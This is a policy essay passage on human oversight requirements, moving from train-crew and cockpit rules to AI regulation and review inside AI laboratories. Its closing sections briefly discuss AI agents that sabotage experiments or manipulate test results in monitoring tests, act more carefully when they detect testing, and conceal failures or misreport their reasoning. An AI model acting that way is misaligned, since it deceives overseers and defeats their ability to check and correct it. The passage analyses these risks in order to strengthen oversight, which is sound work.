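American freight railways had been cutting train crews for decades before the 2024 crew rule set a minimum of two people. According to the Eleventh Circuit, crews shrank from about five in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as equipment improved, and some railways had since gone down to one. Researchers could in principle compare results before and after the cuts, and between railways, but the lack of mileage figures for one-person trains hinders both comparisons.

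When it issued the rule, the Federal Railroad Administration said it lacked the data to put a money value on the benefits, so it described them in words. Its clearest example was an engineer who collapses in a locomotive that has no device to stop the train. It counted preventing such an accident as a benefit "even if the type of accident foreseen has not yet occurred". A device called an alerter already does this. If the engineer stops working the controls, it sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes, after about two minutes at low speed. The same rule requires alerters on the one-person trains it allows smaller railways to run. The agency's example therefore supports requiring an alerter at least as much as it supports requiring a second person.

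The second person on a train, the conductor, also looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In Casselton, North Dakota, in 2013, an oil train hit a derailed grain train, and a crew of more than one person kept the fire from getting out of control. The case shows that extra crew can matter after an accident, but not how often they do, or whether a local fire brigade or a roving conductor in a truck would have managed.

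The rule is also less suited to cross-checking than its supporters suggest. The federal code, as published by eCFR, lets the second crew member ride anywhere on the train as long as the two crew members can talk directly. A crew member outside the cab can help in an emergency but cannot notice that the engineer has misread a signal. The code also allows a one-person crew on certain passenger and tourist trains.

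The Association of American Railroads' *crew size* says that no evidence links crew size to safety, and that one-person crews run successfully in the United States and abroad. The regulator has admitted nearly the same about the evidence, but we would expect none if nobody has counted the miles. The success of one-person crews would be persuasive only if the trains were alike. A railway will probably try one-person crews on its easiest routes, and a foreign railway may run shorter trains with different signalling.

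Politics explains the rule's history better than any new finding about crew size. The first Trump administration withdrew the earlier proposal in 2019. Labour unions then campaigned for crew levels during the scrutiny that followed a 2023 derailment and chemical fire in East Palestine, Ohio, the radio station WDEZ reports. When the Biden administration issued the rule, transport secretary Pete Buttigieg said in a U.S. Department of Transportation announcement that "common sense" called for at least two people on large freight trains, some more than three miles long. In 2026 the second Trump administration defended the rule in court, and the engineers' union, BLET, gave the administration full credit. More than 98.5 per cent of some 13,500 public comments supported the rule, which shows how well its supporters had organised.

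The rule has been in force since June 2024, and the court left it in place in August 2026. That decision does not establish that the evidence for the rule is sound, because the law requires the regulator to make safety rules "as necessary", and the majority read this as discretion over when to act, according to Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*. The railways complained that the regulator had ignored the second person's wages. The majority gave this little weight, partly because the regulator might still approve one-person crews. Judge Branch, in dissent, thought the omission was reason enough to reject the rule.

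Researchers could gather better evidence on trains, because train accidents are far more common than airliner crashes. In 2022 human error caused 1.34 accidents per million train miles, or about 67 per 50 million miles. If one-person crews on similar trains had a rate 50% higher, they would have about 100 accidents over the same distance, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers would need the mileage of one-person trains and a set of two-person trains on comparable routes. The annual reports that specially approved operations must file under the rule could supply some of this data, if the regulator approves enough operations. Researchers would still learn little about the risk of a disaster on the scale of Lac-Mégantic, because such disasters are too rare for this kind of comparison.

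### Where removal did harm, and where nobody could tell

Harm was clearest where nobody remained who could do the missing person's job. On American charter flights in the 1980s where a pilot collapsed, people died only when there was no second pilot. Michigan's fraud system had a higher error rate in the cases that no official reviewed, though these may have differed from the reviewed cases. The harm was less clear in the emergency departments, where a trained clinician still treated every patient and results were somewhat worse on average.

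Where a competent person remained and the outcome was rare, researchers usually found no difference, but their studies could not have detected a moderate one. This was true of the anaesthesia opt-outs and of the removal of the flight engineer from airliners. Such results make a large harm unlikely where the person really left, as the flight engineer did. They rule out less in anaesthesia, because the policy changed the kind of anaesthetist for so few patients. Supporters of removal tend to go too far by treating these results as proof of safety, and opponents by dismissing them.

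A state can repeal a requirement while its hospitals carry on as before, because of habit, insurers or a shortage of people to take over. Using a repeal as evidence therefore requires first checking how many jobs were actually handed over. Conversely, a regulator approved Sedasys, but the requirement for an anaesthesia professional nearby stayed in force, so clinics never used it routinely without one. The best evidence on using it without one still comes from the 496 patients in the company's own trial.

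## What should rules for overseeing AI take from these cases?

The study of nurse anaesthetists counted deaths and complications, which is the right way to judge someone whose job is to prevent them. But a rule can also require a person for reasons other than accuracy or protecting jobs. Somebody may have to answer for the outcome, a person who loses a benefit or goes to prison may deserve a hearing, and a professional may refuse an order that a machine would carry out. These are serious reasons to keep people involved in AI decisions, but each holds only under certain conditions.

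### Someone to answer for the outcome

A machine's decision can leave the person it harms with nobody to hold responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from India, where ration shops check customers against a national biometric database called Aadhaar. When these checks led to someone being denied food, no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

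A rule could require a named person to approve each decision, but without real control that person may become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame when the technology fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of its operator.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the sensor reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other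 was doing. Airbus knew about the icing problem and was beginning to replace the sensors, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system disabled the car's own emergency braking while the system was driving. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and that the safety driver might face charges.

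These operators were partly to blame. The Air France pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover, and the safety driver may have been watching a video. Elish chose famous accidents and studied mainly how the press covered them, so the cases show that operators can get too much of the blame, but not how often they do.

Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The operators could not see the malfunction, and inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault before the story became public. *How Humans Judge Machines*, which reports experiments with 5,904 people, found that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. Operators are probably at most risk of blame when they were visibly at the controls and the news broke before anyone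 had investigated.

Accountability is therefore a good reason to require a person only if that person could have changed the outcome. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions for this that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. A clerk who approves a decision every few seconds does not meet these conditions, but the executive who chose the software and set the clerk's workload might. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the person in the loop towards the people who create the product.

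### A hearing and the freedom to refuse

People may accept a painful decision more readily if someone has listened to them and given reasons. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which a legal decision seemed less legitimate the more AI was involved. But how the data had been gathered mattered far more, so adding a person may not fix what people object to most.

Involving a person can also make a decision look fairer without making it fairer. The German bank's loan consultants met customers face to face but could not change the software's answer, so a customer who explained their circumstances to a consultant could not get a refusal reversed. An article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, argues that courts and agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what prison or the loss of benefits would mean. That requires the listener to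 have a say in the outcome.

This reason is strong for a prison sentence or a benefit claim but weak for an X-ray, where the patient mainly needs the right answer and somebody to explain it. It does not always require a person to review every case, since an agency could offer a hearing to anyone who asks. But many people will not know they can ask, and a remedy may come months after benefit payments stop. For serious decisions, the agency should offer the hearing before it acts. Michigan's MIDAS system did not do this, and it garnished the wages of people who had never seen its questionnaire.

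A reviewer who is free to refuse can protect people from a bad employer as well as a bad machine. This protection depends on what happens to reviewers who refuse. A physician has a licence and duties that an employer cannot cancel, but most people who check software have neither. If they would be fired for refusing, the employer still makes the decision, and their signature shifts some of the blame to them. A rule that relies on reviewers being able to refuse should therefore explicitly protect those who do and require a record of each refusal.

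### What the law requires so far

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known general rule on human oversight, covers "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Where appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since physicians trained in AI still reasoned worse when a language model gave them bad advice.

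Article 14's closest equivalent to a two-pilot rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. But the EU or a member state can waive this by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

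These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

Regulators could use the delay to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, the overseer would monitor the system for a while, and the auditor would count how many of its errors they noticed and correctly overrode. The checklist is much cheaper, but like counting the pilots in a cockpit,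 it doesn't show whether the overseer can catch errors. The paper suggests combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

The United States leaves much of the oversight of AI to the states. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that states had passed one AI-related law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Thirty-one states had set up committees to study AI, and the 18 committee reports published so far gave more attention to its benefits than to its risks. Some states require a human reviewer for particular uses. Washington State, for example, requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that use facial recognition. Utah's draft law on clinical AI also defines what counts as meaningful review.

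### Can a human safeguard make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm. Of the 41 he examined from around the world, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

An agency can get around the first kind of policy by adding a person who approves everything. The second kind assumes that people use their discretion well. Green cites research showing that London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Facts that the score left out may have justified some of these overrides, but they do not explain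 the racial gap well. The third kind usually relies on explaining the algorithm to the reviewer, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong answers more.

Green's second argument is that an ineffective reviewer makes a bad system easier to adopt and its owners harder to blame. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed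 to, it needs better evidence than a judge's discretion.

He proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing, show by experiment that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. The algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much individual judgement the decision needs.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
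|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows it helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows it helps |

Green's evidence suggests that nobody should assume oversight works, but it does not show that oversight never works. Green mentions a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Experienced radiologists also reject false alarms on mammograms.

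*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accepts that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but argues that good design can avoid this. It would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a rubber stamp would not count. It also divides the work into layers. A radiologist might correct one patient's report, a developer might watch for falling accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the system. These layers would help with failures like that of Epic's sepsis program, which no doctor could see in a single case. But the framework only describes how to organise oversight, and does not provide evidence that a particular arrangement reduces harm.

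Green responds to such proposals by arguing that even perfect reviewers could not justify some systems, such as one that accurately carries out unjust surveillance. That is true, but the objection is to the task itself and would apply equally if people did all the work.

The train crew dispute exposes a weakness in Green's own proposal. He puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the algorithm, which will usually lose if evidence is scarce. Officials who decide without an algorithm would face no test, even if they make more mistakes. Public approval may not correct this, because organised groups can dominate a consultation, as supporters of two-person crews did. A fairer version would test the existing human process alongside the new one.

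### How to write the requirement

A rule should state what the required person is there to do. When American regulators put flight engineers on the DC-6, the engineer could not reach the controls, so the regulators changed their reason for having one. People who oversee AI can be in a similar position. Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds for each. The experts knew only that university rules required someone to look for errors. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they said they needed a clear idea of their role. An instruction to check borderline grades, or to look for one type of error, would have given them a feasible, measurable task.

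Once the job is clear, the institution should measure how well people do it. If the job is to catch errors, the institution can plant some in the reviewer's ordinary work and have a second team recheck a sample of the outputs the reviewer overruled. Both checks are necessary, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 27 to 73 per cent. If the reviewer catches 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent. But frequent planted errors would make reviewers more alert than usual. At one per hundred cases, planting 100 errors takes 10,000 cases, so small institutions would have to pool their results. The US Navy's gunnery test on dry land shows why institutions should run such tests under the normal workload.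 If a reviewer misses a planted error, the institution has to withdraw it before it affects anyone.

The rule should then fix in advance which results would reduce human review and which would restore it. *Staged withdrawal* means reducing human review in steps, each taken only after a measured result at the previous one. The FDA's plan for the Sedasys sedation machine set a threshold of two rescues by an anaesthesia professional, at which that professional would have had to stay in the building. Utah's three phases set the number of renewals for each step, but mostly measured how often doctors and the AI agreed.

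Suppose a benefits agency uses software to make decisions and will accept one serious error in 1,000. By the rule of three, the agency could stop reviewing every decision once it had reviewed 3,000 in a row without finding a serious error. Software with a true error rate of one in 10,000 would pass this test about three times in four. The agency could then review a random 5 per cent of its 100,000 decisions a year. It would expect five serious errors in that sample at the acceptable rate, and 20 if the rate rose to four in 1,000.

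The agency might therefore decide that 12 serious errors in a year would bring back full review. This threshold would trigger full review by mistake about one year in 180, and would miss a rise in the error rate to four in 1,000 about one time in 50. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every serious error, so reviewers should judge the sampled cases before seeing the machine's answer. The return to full review should also be automatic. Otherwise the agency would have to admit a failure and find money for reviewers at the same time, and it would be tempted to wait for more data.

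The affected occupation should see the evidence and be consulted, but should not make the final decision. Utah's medical and pharmacy boards were right to question a heart-rhythm drug on Doctronic's list, although the medical board also made a much broader claim without data. The same limits should apply to developers. Aircraft manufacturers knew the most about their plans for flying with one pilot awake, but withheld important details from the European researchers.

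The three outsiders who settled the 1981 dispute over airline crews are a good model, except that they dismissed the simulator comparison the pilots' union wanted. Each side should therefore have the right to propose a test, and the deciding body should have to run it or explain in writing why not.

Finally, a rule that depends on human skill has to preserve it. The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people out of oversight work and giving them regular practice at the task itself. However, AI helps doctors find more adenomas during colonoscopies, so a patient whose doctor switched it off to stay in practice might be worse off. Doctors could instead practise on recordings with known answers, which would also show whether their skill was declining. Beginners need more than this, because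 someone who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill.

### Should AI overseers be a licensed profession?

*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a new occupation, the AI Architect, to oversee AI. The law would require an architect to sign off certain AI systems during development and deployment. Architects would carry insurance and be personally liable for negligence, and a court could bar them from practising. Their professional duties would come before their employer's wishes, and the employer could not dismiss them for carrying out those duties.

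NiFhaolain and colleagues argue that companies exist partly to shield individuals from liability, so regulation needs people who remain responsible. They found that Ireland regulates 229 professions and requires 69 of them to carry insurance, all in work that affects health, safety or rights. That shows where legislators chose to use licensing, but not whether it prevents harm. The study of American midwives is better evidence of whether it does, because maternal deaths fell when states set standards for midwives.

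The proposal's best feature is its protection for people who refuse. Its main risk is that it would give architects a new jurisdiction, in Abbott's sense, and an occupational interest of their own. They would gain work whenever the law required another signature, and would probably help decide what new entrants must study. In disciplinary and negligence cases, they would have to satisfy experts in their own field rather than lay people. They would also have to agree the boundaries of their work with everyone else who builds software. Canada restricts the title of software engineer, but its engineering regulators have had trouble controlling the work because it overlaps with ordinary software development.

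An architect could also become a moral crumple zone. NiFhaolain and colleagues say that personal liability would not absolve the company, but one person would still be signing for a system that hundreds of others had built. By Stigler's reasoning, an occupation that works for a few large companies would struggle to win licensing if those companies opposed it. If they supported it, legislators should ask whether the companies wanted someone else to blame.

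Governments could start more narrowly by protecting anyone in a designated oversight role from dismissal for refusing to approve a system, and by opening the role to anyone who passes a test of spotting planted errors. This would be harder to inspect than a job title, but no occupation would control who could do the work.

### Human review inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories face the same decision about their own staff. Their engineers and researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, to write code and run experiments. The people who review this work are also building the systems that would make their review unnecessary. Their review usually depends on company policy, which managers can change more easily than a licensing law or a union contract.

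Both the employer and its researchers gain from speed. A company that waits for human approval may fall behind a rival that does not, and an agent that works overnight brings researchers their own results sooner. Professional identity could therefore work differently here than it does among pilots. An engineer who takes pride in understanding every line of code may insist on reading it, while one who cares mainly about discoveries may be glad to stop. AI researchers may therefore give up their role too early, unlike pilots and physicians, who may defend theirs for too long. If a dangerous flaw gets through, much of the harm could fall on people outside the company.

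Other software teams already find it hard to keep up with AI-generated code. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in March and April 2026 with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and telecommunications. At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, AI generated 22 per cent of the production code. Another interviewee called AI "a genius junior engineer" whose work needed constant validation. The paper also cites research showing that AI produces code faster than people can review it. None of the 18 worked at an AI laboratory, where the pressure to move fast is probably greater.

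Overloaded reviewers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Some users had approved so many requests that they no longer paid close attention. If the laboratory's reviewers did the same, its records would still show a person approving every step.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a more useful measure. In a realistic but isolated copy of its research environment, a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden vulnerabilities or manipulate test results. The company would then report what share of these actions its oversight caught, overall and for each type of task. This applies the planted-error test to deliberate sabotage. The test would be difficult to set up, and a system told to cheat may do so more clumsily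 than one that cheats without being told to. The company should also report false alarms.

A laboratory could use results for each type of task to decide where to keep human review. If its monitors caught nearly all sabotage in routine code but little in test results, reviewers should spend their time on the test results. Work that affects the oversight itself, such as changes to monitoring software, should be among the last to lose human review, because an error there can hide errors everywhere else. Outsiders should design some of the attacks and see all of the results, so that the laboratory isn't evaluating itself, as Doctronic largely did in Utah.

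### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation and medicine are imperfect guides to AI, partly because AI models change quickly. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so evidence about its crew stays relevant. A company may replace an AI model within months, before the old one has made enough decisions to allow the next stage of withdrawing human review. An agency could rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update and return to fuller review until the new version passes. But if each update arrives before enough evidence has built up, staged withdrawal may never get past its first stage.

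Copies of a model also share their errors. A radiologist's blind spot affects that radiologist's patients, and a colleague may notice it. The same flaw in a model affects every hospital that uses it, and a second copy is likely to miss it too. So having one copy check another is a much weaker safeguard than having two pilots check each other.

Shared errors also make a perfect record weaker evidence. The rule of three assumes that each decision is an independent test. Suppose that 3,000 decisions cover only 100 kinds of case, and that the model gets every case of a given kind right or every one wrong. A perfect record then amounts to 100 tests instead of 3,000. It shows only that the model fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of kinds, whereas 3,000 independent tests would have put the error rate below about one in 1,000. An agency should therefore count the kinds of case the model has handled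 as well as the decisions it has made.

Unlike an autopilot, an AI agent might work out from its instructions or surroundings that someone is testing it, and behave more carefully. If it did, a good record under full review would not predict what it would do later. Choosing which outputs to review only after the agent has finished would make it harder for the agent to adapt, though it could still do so if it recognised the whole test environment. Reviewers also need to look at what the agent did, because agents can give misleading accounts of their reasoning and conceal failures in their reports, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

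Oversight is hardest when people cannot judge the work at all. In breast screening, a biopsy or a later diagnosis eventually shows who was right. When an AI system designs an experiment or recommends an economic policy, there may be no such answer for years. Planted errors help only with mistakes that people know how to make and recognise, so a reviewer might catch all of them and still miss an error that no human would have thought of.

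In that situation, adding reviewers may achieve little, and it is safer to limit what the system can do. Bosch and colleagues suggest that an AI system's authority should match an organisation's ability to support it responsibly, though they have not yet tested whether organisations that follow this rule have fewer failures. Utah applied a similar idea when it limited an AI to choosing among eight acne treatments with mild side effects. Even if nobody can tell how many errors the reviewers catch, a regulator can limit how much money a system may move, or require a delay during which a person can still reverse its actions.
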